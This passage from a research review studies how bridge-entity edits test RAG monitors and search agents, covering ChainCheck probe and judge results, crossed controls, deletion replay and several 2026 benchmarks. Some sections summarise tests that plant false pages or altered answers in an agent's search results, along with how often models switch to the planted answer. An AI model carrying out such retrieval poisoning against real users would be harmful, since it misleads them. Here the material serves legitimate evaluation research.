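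The seven trained systems learned from original and broken versions of MuSiQue questions, but not renamed ones. Every edited context in that training data was insufficient, so a system could do equally well by learning to detect either broken chains or edits.

ChainCheck came out of a failed comparison. Han and colleagues expected the readout with passage attention to beat the layer-36 probe by at least 0.05 on the ordinary score, but it beat the probe by only 0.022 because the probe already scored 0.970. Controls they had added before reading the test results then suggested that much of the probe's score came from detecting edits.

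### MuSiQue: high scores, mostly from the edit

The table gives results for 324 MuSiQue test questions with real substitute names.

| System | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-36 probe | 0.968 | −0.025 | 0.438 | −0.463 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.912 | 0.120 | 0.265 | −0.145 |
| Layer mix | 0.971 | 0.157 | 0.312 | −0.154 |
| Passage pooling | 0.989 | 0.176 | 0.441 | −0.265 |
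| Passage attention | 0.992 | 0.228 | 0.420 | −0.191 |
| Adapted model, readout | 0.997 | 0.343 | 0.441 | −0.099 |
| Adapted model, one-word answer | 0.994 | 0.395 | 0.438 | −0.043 |
| Untrained judge | 0.889 | 0.312 | 0.102 | 0.210 |

The layer-36 probe ranked the original above the broken version 97% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling the renamed version from the broken one, and the 95% confidence interval for its chain effect runs from −0.080 to 0.031. The other trained systems responded somewhat to the break, but more to the edit. All the trained systems except the last-layer probe had edit effects between 0.312 and 0.441. The untrained judge had the lowest ordinary score and the only positive selectivity.

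With invented substitute names, the judge's edit effect fell from 0.102 to 0.000, while the trained systems' effects stayed between 0.299 and 0.491. This is consistent with the judge's reacting partly to conflicts between the edits and its stored information about real people. However, the two sets contain different questions, so other differences may have contributed.

Han and colleagues defined selectivity after seeing these results, so they then fixed their hypotheses and tested them on 122 more MuSiQue questions. The trained systems again responded more to the edit than to the break, and the judge's selectivity was 0.139, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.262. But many of these questions share documents, which makes them less informative than 122 independent ones. Resampling whole groups of linked questions widened the judge's interval to between −0.089 and 0.341.

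Untrained judges aren't always selective either. On the same 122 questions, Gemma-4-31B-it had a selectivity of 0.381, while phi-4's was −0.205.

### 2WikiMultiHopQA: large chain effects

Without retraining, the same seven trained systems had larger chain effects on 295 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, ranging from 0.303 to 0.466. Their edit effects remained substantial, at 0.225 to 0.446, but six of the seven now had positive selectivity. The exception was the layer-36 probe, with a selectivity of −0.078. Its chain effect was 0.303, whereas the researchers had detected no chain effect for it on the MuSiQue test questions.

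Page titles were a likely explanation for the difference, because the later passage's title in the broken version doesn't match the name in the earlier passage. Han and colleagues replaced every title with a neutral placeholder. This lowered the chain effect by 0.061 for the layer-36 probe and by 0.045 for the passage-attention readout, and had no detectable effect on the judge. Titles therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference. The 2WikiMultiHopQA contexts also contain fewer passages and different types of question, but nobody has tested whether either matters.

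The 2WikiMultiHopQA results are also less certain than the number of questions suggests, because about three quarters of the records belong to a single group linked by shared documents. If that group is unusual, it could have a large influence on the results.

### HotpotQA: the earlier patterns do not replicate

To get independent cases, Han and colleagues built a set of 2,276 HotpotQA questions that share no supporting documents with each other or with the earlier sets. They tested two patterns from MuSiQue: that all six of the trained systems covered by the hypothesis respond more to edits than to breaks, and that the untrained Qwen judge has positive selectivity. (The last-layer probe was a reference system outside the hypothesis.)

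| System | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-36 probe | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 | −0.240 (−0.262 to −0.216) |
| Layer mix | 0.996 | 0.355 | 0.358 | −0.004 (−0.021 to 0.022) |
| Passage attention | 0.994 | 0.365 | 0.436 | −0.071 (−0.090 to −0.059) |
| Adapted model, one-word answer | 0.998 | 0.456 | 0.474 | −0.018 (−0.029 to −0.008) |
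| Untrained Qwen3.8-27B judge | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 (−0.007 to 0.042) |
| Untrained phi-4 judge | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.210 | −0.027 (−0.057 to 0.004) |
| Untrained Gemma-4-31B-it judge | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 | 0.276 (0.257 to 0.294) |

Neither pattern held. Five of the six trained systems responded more to the edit than to the broken chain, but the layer mix responded about equally to both. The Qwen judge's selectivity interval includes zero because it responded about as strongly to the edit as to the break. It still responded to the break, ranking the renamed version above the broken one 82% of the time.

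The adapted model with a one-word answer ranked the original above the renamed version 97% of the time and the renamed version above the broken one 96% of the time. This is close to the ranking that makes selectivity uninformative. The model could still be useful as a monitor if both intact versions scored above its threshold for answering, but ChainCheck only compares rankings, so it doesn't show where that threshold would fall.

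Gemma-4-31B-it had by far the highest selectivity, but its ordinary score was lower than every trained system's. A developer choosing a monitor by ordinary score would not have chosen the one whose ranking depended least on the edit.

These are the best data in the study because the cases are independent. But the HotpotQA records and the trained systems are not public, so outside researchers can rerun only the untrained judges, and only on the MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA records.

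### Matching the number of edits

On the 122 additional MuSiQue questions, the layer-36 probe's chain effect was −0.205. The probe ranked the broken version above the renamed one about 70% of the time, as if a broken chain were better. A monitor that counted edits would also rank the broken version higher, because the renamed version has one more edit.

Han and colleagues therefore made a second broken version that, like the renamed version, has edits in both passages. In the Salt Road case, document A would name Ines Falk and document B would name Karin Voss. With this version, the probe's chain effect rose from −0.205 to 0.180, so the probe now ranked the renamed version higher 68% of the time. With invented names, the effect rose from −0.276 to 0.306.

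The earlier negative value was therefore not a stable property of the probe. The obvious explanation is that the extra edit had lowered the renamed version's score, but the new version may also be easier to detect for other reasons, such as reading less naturally or containing two new names instead of one. The probe's selectivity on these questions was still −0.279 after matching.

Matching changed selectivity more on HotpotQA. The layer-36 probe's selectivity rose from −0.240 to −0.019, and the Qwen judge's from 0.018 to 0.171. The other trained systems scored between −0.002 and 0.132 after matching. Much of the apparent preference for edits over breaks therefore came from comparing two edits with one.

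Redirecting edits could be another way to match the edits. If a single edit makes document A name Tomas Reyes, the context is sufficient because document C gives his country of birth. If a single edit to the same passage names someone whose birthplace no document gives, the context is insufficient. ChainCheck doesn't include this comparison, which would also connect the test of the monitor to a predicted new answer.

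### The crossed control

Matching the number of edits doesn't remove every cue, because one substitute name may simply look odder than another. The crossed control balances the names by using each edited passage in both an intact and a broken chain:

| | Document B is about Karin Voss | Document B is about Ines Falk |
|---|---|---|
| **Document A names Karin Voss** | intact | broken |
| **Document A names Ines Falk** | broken | intact |

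Han and colleagues compare each of the two intact versions with each of the two broken ones, average the four win rates and subtract 0.5. The result is zero for any monitor that scores the passages separately and adds up the scores.

To see why, let *a(x)* be what document A adds to the total when it names *x*, and let *b(x)* be the same for document B. Write *V* for Voss and *F* for Falk. Each comparison changes one document, so the other document's score cancels out:

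| Intact version | Broken version | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Voss in both | Falk in A, Voss in B | *a(V) − a(F)* |
| Falk in both | Voss in A, Falk in B | *a(F) − a(V)* |
| Voss in both | Voss in A, Falk in B | *b(V) − b(F)* |
| Falk in both | Falk in A, Voss in B | *b(F) − b(V)* |

The first two differences are equal and opposite, as are the last two, so each win for the intact version comes with a loss and each tie comes with another tie. The average win rate is therefore exactly 0.5. This holds whatever the passage scores reflect, including how strange a name looks. Only a monitor that responds to the combination of passages can score above zero.

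*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) also crosses two changes, adding missing support and deleting irrelevant text. However, it examines whether these changes repair a wrong answer, not what a monitor detects.

On 2,214 of the HotpotQA questions, all 11 systems in the crossed control scored well above zero, from 0.308 for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge (an 81% win rate) to 0.484 for the adapted model with a readout (98%). The layer-36 probe scored 0.407, so it too was responding to more than the passages taken separately. Every system also scored above zero on two smaller sets of new questions.

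A program that only checks whether the bridge name in the earlier passage equals the title of the later one reaches the maximum of 0.5. It doesn't use the question, the relation between the novel and its author, or the country of birth. The crossed control is therefore evidence that these systems respond to whether the names match, but it can't show that they reason from one fact to the next.

A monitor can reasonably use matching names as a cue, but matching names alone isn't enough. A string comparison would wrongly reject a chain if one document says "M. Lind" and the other says "Mara Lind". It would wrongly accept a chain if document B describes a different Mara Lind, or says only that she grew up in Norway. Testing whether a monitor does more than compare names requires cases like these.

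The systems also kept responding to edits that did not change whether the context was sufficient. Han and colleagues gave them pairs of broken contexts that shared the same later passage, but one context in each pair had an extra edit in the earlier passage. Neither context was sufficient, yet every system ranked the less edited one higher between 66% and 87% of the time.

The rankings also depend slightly on batching. Grouping the same contexts into different batches changed how Gemma-4-31B-it ranked the original and broken versions on 17 of 2,214 questions. One context's score moved by 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers could not explain why.

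### A near-perfect score without reading the chain

A simple scorer based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides the clearest evidence that edits can inflate the ordinary score. It measures how probable each passage is under the model, and an unexpected name makes a passage less probable. Because it scores each passage separately, it can't detect whether the passages form a chain, and its score on the crossed control is exactly zero. Yet it reached 0.997 on the ordinary comparison of original and broken contexts.

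The 11 systems scored between 0.732 and 0.998 on the same comparison. A score of 0.99 on these data is therefore not evidence that a monitor checked the chain. The result shows that this cue was available and sufficient, but not that the monitors used it.

Other judges also detected the edits. When Han and colleagues asked three models whether a single passage read naturally, the average probability of "yes" was 0.50 to 0.60 lower for the edited later passages than for the originals. The two substitutes in the crossed control received almost the same ratings, which supports using them interchangeably.

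### Deleting, replacing or renaming

The edits in ChainCheck's negative cases can be detected, but simpler ways of making a context insufficient also leave traces. The table shows how well simple cues separate complete contexts from insufficient ones.

| How the tester made the context insufficient | Dataset | Cue | Pair AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted all supporting passages | MuSiQue | relevance, word overlap and length | 0.959 |
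| Deleted one hop | MuSiQue | relevance, word overlap and length | 0.922 |
| Replaced a supporting passage with a distractor | HotpotQA | word overlap with the question | 0.941 |
| Renamed the bridge in the later passage | MuSiQue | relevance, word overlap and length | 0.568 |
| Renamed the bridge in the later passage | HotpotQA | probability of each passage's text | 0.997 |

Renaming removes most of the cues that deletion leaves, but it adds a new cue, an unexpected name, that a language model could detect even though the surface classifier couldn't. The two renaming rows differ in dataset as well as cue, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of the cue's effect.

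The row for replaced passages comes from *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026). They kept the number of passages fixed, but a distractor usually shares fewer important words with the question than the passage it replaces. Adding the same 20 passages to both versions lowered the score for that cue from 0.941 to 0.510. A classifier that read the passages without the question still scored 0.743, so other differences between the versions remained.

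These cues affect the scores of real monitors. Chen and colleagues tested their own scorer, RINSE, which combines coverage of the question, the presence of a possible answer and a small model's activations. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.853 on all pairs and 0.776 on pairs where the word-overlap cue was equal. The score of GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model used as a judge, fell less, from 0.764 to 0.709. Its yes-or-no verdicts often tied, and ties count as half, so its scores may understate what a graded rating would achieve.

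They also compared complete and incomplete contexts without editing them, using 3,149 questions for which one retriever had returned every supporting passage and another had missed at least one. RINSE ranked the complete context higher 81.3% of the time on average across five datasets, and GPT-6 Luna did so 80.0% of the time. This comparison resembles ChainCheck's missing version, though the retrieved contexts can differ in many passages. Always choosing the same retriever would have scored as high as 79.6% on one dataset.

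The way testers build insufficient cases also affects training. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained fact-checking models to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Models whose insufficient training cases contained only placeholder text detected the placeholder perfectly but detected none of 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related but insufficient. Training on closely related evidence raised the detection rate on these cases to 69.1%. ChainCheck's trained systems had a subtler version of this problem, because an edit marked every insufficient context in their training data.

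### Entity swaps in other verifier tests

Entity swaps don't always test the bridge. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested a verifier that decides whether documents support a proposed answer to a question, refute it or are insufficient. To create refuted cases, they changed the answer and left the supporting documents alone. In the Salt Road case, this would mean proposing Peru while document B still gives Norway. To create insufficient cases, they removed or replaced evidence.

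In every comparison, their verifier rated the proposed answer as more likely to be supported when the evidence was complete than when it was incomplete. It also beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 0.895 to 0.728 on F1 averaged over the three labels. But a baseline using only word overlap scored 0.610, and the verifier's score fell to 0.837 without the retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the dataset. There was no edited context with an intact chain, so we can't tell from these results whether the verifier was responding to missing evidence or to how the dataset was built.

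Qiu and colleagues' verifier beat GPT-4o on the constructed cases, but the ranking reversed on HaluBench, a dataset of unsupported answers without these controlled evidence conditions. There, GPT-4o scored 0.739 F1 at finding unsafe answers and the verifier scored 0.334. HaluBench's answers were also longer and came from other domains, so edit traces are only one possible reason for the reversal.

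### Failures that models produce themselves

Trained probes can outperform untrained judges even when the data contain no edits. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used 2,700 responses that six language models had written from supplied passages, with human labels for unsupported content. A probe on the activations of a separate model reading each response had an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the model. Prompting the same models to judge the responses directly gave only 0.418 to 0.728, though the researchers used a single prompt that they hadn't tuned. They caution that the probe may have learned the annotators' conventions instead of whether the passages support a response. It transferred well to another question-answering dataset (0.837 to 0.943) but much less well to summaries (0.643 to 0.704).

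Verifiers that compare a response's claims with the documents can miss failures in its reasoning. Chu and colleagues (September 2026) tested three existing verifiers of this kind, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, on 145 responses in which the documents supported every step but the reasoning did not address the question or did not establish the answer given. With each verifier set to flag at most 5% of reliable responses, the best one caught 11.0% of these failures. The best detection rate for responses with an unsupported step was 40.8%.

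Two judges that checked the other links did better, even without seeing the documents. The judge that checked whether the reasoning addressed the question caught 42.1% of the 145 failures, and the one that checked whether the reasoning established the answer caught 42.8%. The models made these mistakes on unedited documents, so traces of editing can't explain the difference. The evidence verifiers missed most of these failures because the reasoning usually contained no unsupported claim.

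## Bridge edits when the model searches for its own documents

In most of the tests so far, the tester gave the model all its documents at once. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads some of the results, and then decides whether to search again or answer. For an agent, the name in document A also determines what to look for next. If the tester edits A to name Tomas Reyes instead of Mara Lind, the agent's next query should be about Reyes, so the tester can predict the query as well as the answer.

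### What to record

For the two-hop Salt Road question, the tester can record five things in each run:

| Record | Original collection | Edited collection | What a mismatch after the edit suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieved | A | A, now naming Reyes | The edit never reached the agent |
| Document read | A | A, now naming Reyes | The agent saw only a title or snippet |
| Next query | Lind's country of birth | Reyes's country of birth | The agent overlooked the name or relied on memory |
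| Next document | B | C | The search engine didn't return C |
| Answer | Norway | Peru | The agent misread C or ignored it |

Researchers need to record separately whether an agent retrieved a document and whether it read it, because many agents first see only a list of results. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), for example, the agent searches 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs with one command, which returns up to ten titles, and opens a paragraph with another.

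Suppose an agent answers 100 questions correctly from the original collection. After the edits, it retrieves the edited document in 90 of those cases, reads it in 80, names the new entity in its next query in 60, retrieves the new continuation in 54 and gives the expected answer in 50. The flip-to-target rate is 50%, and the largest drop, from 80 to 60, is between reading the document and writing the next query.

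How often an edit reaches the agent can differ a lot between models. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the answers in live search results and ran each of 418 questions three times with each of six models. The altered answer reached the model in 887 to 1,246 of the 1,254 runs, depending on the model. They counted only those runs when they measured how often a model used the altered answer. Otherwise, a model that never saw an edit would have looked like one that ignored it.

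The agent's next query can be hard to classify because it may name neither person, as in "birthplace of the author of *The Salt Road*", or may name Lind before the agent has seen document A. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of how much search agents rely on memory, found that more than half of every model's queries used information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. The tester should therefore note where each name in a query first appeared. If Reyes first appears in document A, a later query that names Reyes is good evidence that the agent used that document.

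### What the searchable collection must contain

The collection must contain document C, and the agent must be able to find it. If the search engine ranks C fiftieth and the agent sees only ten results, the edit has in effect broken the chain. The tester can run several likely queries about Reyes in advance to check that C ranks about as high as B does for the same queries about Lind.

No unedited page should still state the old fact. A tester who supplies the context, as Yun and colleagues do with their rewritten passages, has only a few pages to check. A searchable collection may have millions, and any of them could name Lind as the novel's author. If an agent double-checks the author and finds such a page, Norway is no longer clearly a wrong answer.

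The search index also has to include the edit. If the tester changes the text only after the search engine has returned it, the engine still ranks document A by its old wording, so a search for Lind finds A and a search for Reyes may not. Titles and snippets need the same change as the page, since an agent may never open the page itself. The planted pages in *Lazy Grounding* (2026) each have a matching title, displayed address, snippet and body. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that plants false pages, also uses neutral document identifiers so that they don't show an agent which page was planted.

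Generating the whole collection from a list of facts avoids most of these problems. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two collections of more than 6,000 pages from the same Wikidata facts. The sentences are identical except that one collection uses real names and the other uses invented ones. They also changed derived names, so when Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. This method renames entities consistently across a whole collection. To make a redirecting edit instead, a tester could change one fact in the list and regenerate every page that mentions it.

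Their results also support using invented names. In a task where agents followed links between pages, 35% of GPT-5-mini's steps through the real-name collection mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page, even though it could read the full pages. This never happened in the invented-name collection. However, the search system in their question-answering tests found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. The original and edited versions should therefore both use invented names, so that this drop in retrieval isn't mistaken for an effect of the edit.

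### Fixed collections and replay

Live web search weakens the prediction because the tester controls neither the pages nor their ranking. Document C might drop out of the results, or a new page might name Lind as the author. If the agent then answers Norway, the tester can't tell whether it ignored the edit or found other evidence.

A fixed collection with a search engine that always returns the same results for the same query removes this uncertainty. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built such a collection from 15,476 invented articles. They add one false article for a single run and remove it afterward, so it can't affect the next question. *DeepStress* (2026) instead uses a language model to write a new document in response to each query. This lets the tester control how reliable each document is, but for a bridge edit the generator would also need the edited facts, or it might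 write a page that names Lind.

Even with a fixed collection, two runs can differ before the agent reaches document A. It might word its first query differently, for example, and read other pages first. Replay avoids this by starting both versions from the same point:

1. Run the agent on the original collection and save its reasoning, queries and results.
2. Find the step at which document A first appears.
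3. Restore everything before that step, show the agent the edited A, and let it continue in the edited collection.
4. Restore the same point again, show it the original A, and let it continue in the original collection.

The second continuation controls for random variation. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding out why an agent failed, does this by comparing new continuations sampled after the agent's original action with continuations from a changed action. Before making any change, it re-executes the saved actions and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte.

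Replay doesn't show whether the edit would have changed the agent's chance of finding document A. It can also mislead if the saved reasoning already names Lind, because the agent has to choose between its own earlier text and the edited document. Full runs on each collection are therefore useful as a second test.

### Deleting each document in turn

In *Bridge Evidence* (July 2026), Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee used replay to measure how much each document mattered to a search agent. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. It could search Wikipedia up to four times per question and saw up to ten paragraphs each time.

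They tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, about 70% of them bridge questions and the rest comparisons. They kept only questions where a keyword search on the question's own words returned every supporting article in the top 50 results. This filter ensures the evidence is available, but it may also favor questions whose second document an agent can find without the bridge name.

For every paragraph the agent read, they deleted that paragraph from the results and replayed the rest of the run. They then compared the two runs in three ways:

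- **Answer:** the original answer's F1 score minus the score after deletion.
- **Next query:** the quality of the results from the original next query minus the quality after deletion. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when supporting documents rank near the top.
- **Effort:** the number of turns after deletion minus the original number.

A positive value means that the paragraph helped. To combine the three, they rescaled each value *x* to (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), using the lowest and highest values in the data, and added the results. If a deletion changes nothing, all three values are zero before rescaling:

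| Component | Observed range | Rescaled value of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | −1 to 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Next query | −1 to 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Effort | −2 to 3 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **1.4** |

A score above 1.4 therefore means the paragraph helped on balance. One extra turn adds 0.2 to the score, as much as a drop of 0.4 in the answer's F1. A paragraph can count as useful even if deleting it only made the agent search once more before reaching the same answer.

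They compared this score with each paragraph's usefulness on its own, which they measured by giving a reader model the question and that paragraph, then subtracting its F1 score with no paragraph. After leaving out 74 runs that ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 observations:

| | Helped a reader on its own | Did not help a reader on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Helped the run** | 1.1% | 35.7% |
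| **Did not help the run** | 2.2% | 61.0% |

The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, so a paragraph's usefulness on its own barely predicted its usefulness to the agent. One example question is about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A paragraph that names Linda Lingle as the governor gives the agent a name to search for, even though it doesn't answer the question.

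### How much the deletion results show

The 35.7% figure is less informative than it looks. Only 3.3% of the observations involved a paragraph that helped the reader on its own, while 36.9% had a score above 1.4. If the two measures were unrelated, 96.7% of that 36.9%, or 35.7% of all observations, would still combine a score above 1.4 with a paragraph that didn't help on its own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out and treat the lack of correlation as the main finding.

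The low correlation could partly reflect a weak measure. The reader's average F1 was only 0.017 with a paragraph and 0.012 without one, so it usually failed either way. The comparison was therefore repeated using two search-ranking scores instead of the reader. The correlation was again close to zero, and 27.2% of paragraphs ranked low but helped the run. This check covers only the 41% of observations on which the two ranking scores agreed.

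They also withdrew an apparent finding about harder questions, that longer searches depend more on bridge documents. The share of paragraphs that helped only the run rose from 22.3% in two-turn runs to 41.6% in four-turn runs, but they had counted the turns after deletion, and that count is part of the effort component. No original run had more than four turns, so a run with four turns after deletion can't be shorter than the original. Its effort value is therefore never negative, which raises its score. This effect alone was large enough to explain the trend.

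Some of the paragraphs that scored above 1.4 may not have supplied anything the agent needed. The average score was 1.391, slightly below the no-effect value, and the answer's F1 rose by about 0.02 on average after a deletion, so harmful and helpful deletions roughly balanced out. Any small change to the text can change what an agent does, even with random sampling off, as it was here. Deleting paragraphs unrelated to the question would show how often this happens.

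The study also tested whether entities from supporting articles appear in the agent's next query. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues called an entity discriminative if it appeared in at least one paragraph from a supporting article and was more typical of those paragraphs than of the other results. Discriminative entities appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in other paragraphs.

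This fits the prediction that an agent will search for the author named in document A. But the matching rule, as described, also counts entities already named in the question, which supporting articles are especially likely to mention. The study also doesn't show that paragraphs that helped the run but not the reader did so by supplying a name. With a stricter cutoff of 1.6 for helping the run, entities in those paragraphs entered the next query 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for entities in paragraphs that helped neither.

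### Why redirecting would show more than deleting

Deleting a document can show that it mattered, but not which fact in it did. If an editor replaced only Lingle's name in the paragraph about her and the agent then searched for the new name, the replacement must have caused the change. The editor would also need to check the other results, because the agent read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962, which would still support the old answer.

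A wrong answer after deletion doesn't show that the agent got the original answer from the documents. In *LiveBrowseComp*, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of one set of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without search tools. When it could search a collection with all the supporting documents removed, it answered only 8.0% correctly. The model seems to have memorized many answers that it abandoned when its searches failed. A redirecting edit avoids this ambiguity because it should lead an agent that relies on the documents to a specific new search and answer.

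### Tests that alter what an agent finds

Several tests from 2026 alter an agent's search results, but most of them plant a false final answer instead of changing a bridge fact.

| Test | Alteration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Song and colleagues, general questions | Replace the answer in live results with a plausible wrong one | 14 models gave the wrong answer in 68.0% of runs on average |
| Yang, Song and colleagues, MuSiQue questions | The same | Models gave the wrong answer in 58.9% of runs on average |
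| *DRNOISE* | Add one page with a false answer to a fixed collection | Four models switched to the false answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved |
| Shah and Ozgur | Put one false article at the top of the first search | GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% |

These rates resemble flip-to-target rates but measure something different. In the last two tests, the true evidence is still in the collection, so an agent that gives the planted answer has made a mistake. After a valid redirecting edit, the new answer is the only one the collection supports. A cautious agent would therefore give the planted answer rarely in those two tests but have a high flip-to-target rate after the edit.

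The results in *DRNOISE* show why tests with supplied documents can't replace tests with search. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 100 tasks when it had to search a collection containing the false page, but 91 when it received all the evidence directly, including the false page. Adding the page to the collection reduced its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks in which it retrieved a complete chain of true records fell from 45 to 16.

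Shah and Ozgur, by contrast, found almost no change in GPT-5's number of tool calls (6.45 before and 6.61 after), although its accuracy fell by 47 points. Counting searches therefore isn't enough to tell whether planted evidence affected an agent. The tester also has to look at what the agent searched for.

The choice of substitute also matters. The models tested by Yang, Song and colleagues gave plausible wrong answers far more often than invented names or implausible numbers and dates (36.9%). An agent may therefore reject an invented author of a real book because the name looks wrong, even if it would have followed a realistic one. If everything in the collection is invented, the new name shouldn't stand out.

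A smaller experiment by Yang, Song and colleagues comes closest to a redirecting edit. Each problem asks the agent to find a literary fact, look up the result in a table supplied with the question, and do a calculation with the number listed there. If the problem were about *The Salt Road*, the search results might name Reyes instead of Lind. The table would have a number for each of them, so the researchers could work out which final number the altered name would lead to.

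The researchers tested six models on 54 such problems. When the altered fact reached the model, the model's final number followed from it in 62.6% of runs on average. This is good evidence that a changed intermediate fact can carry through to a search agent's answer. But the second step uses the supplied table, so there is no next query to check. The problems also use only nine different facts, and the researchers altered the calculator's output in the same runs, although their grading separates the two errors.

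No published test from 2026 seems to edit a bridge document in a search collection and then check the next query, the citations and the final answer together. Checking the citations would be useful because an agent that answers Peru should cite the edited A and the unchanged C. The agent in *Bridge Evidence* had to cite its documents, but the usefulness score doesn't include the citations.

There is even less evidence about images. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) classifies cases in which an agent answers without properly using an image, or follows search results that contradict it. A bridge edit could directly test whether an agent uses the image by changing the author's name in a photograph of the novel's cover and checking whether the agent's next query names Reyes.
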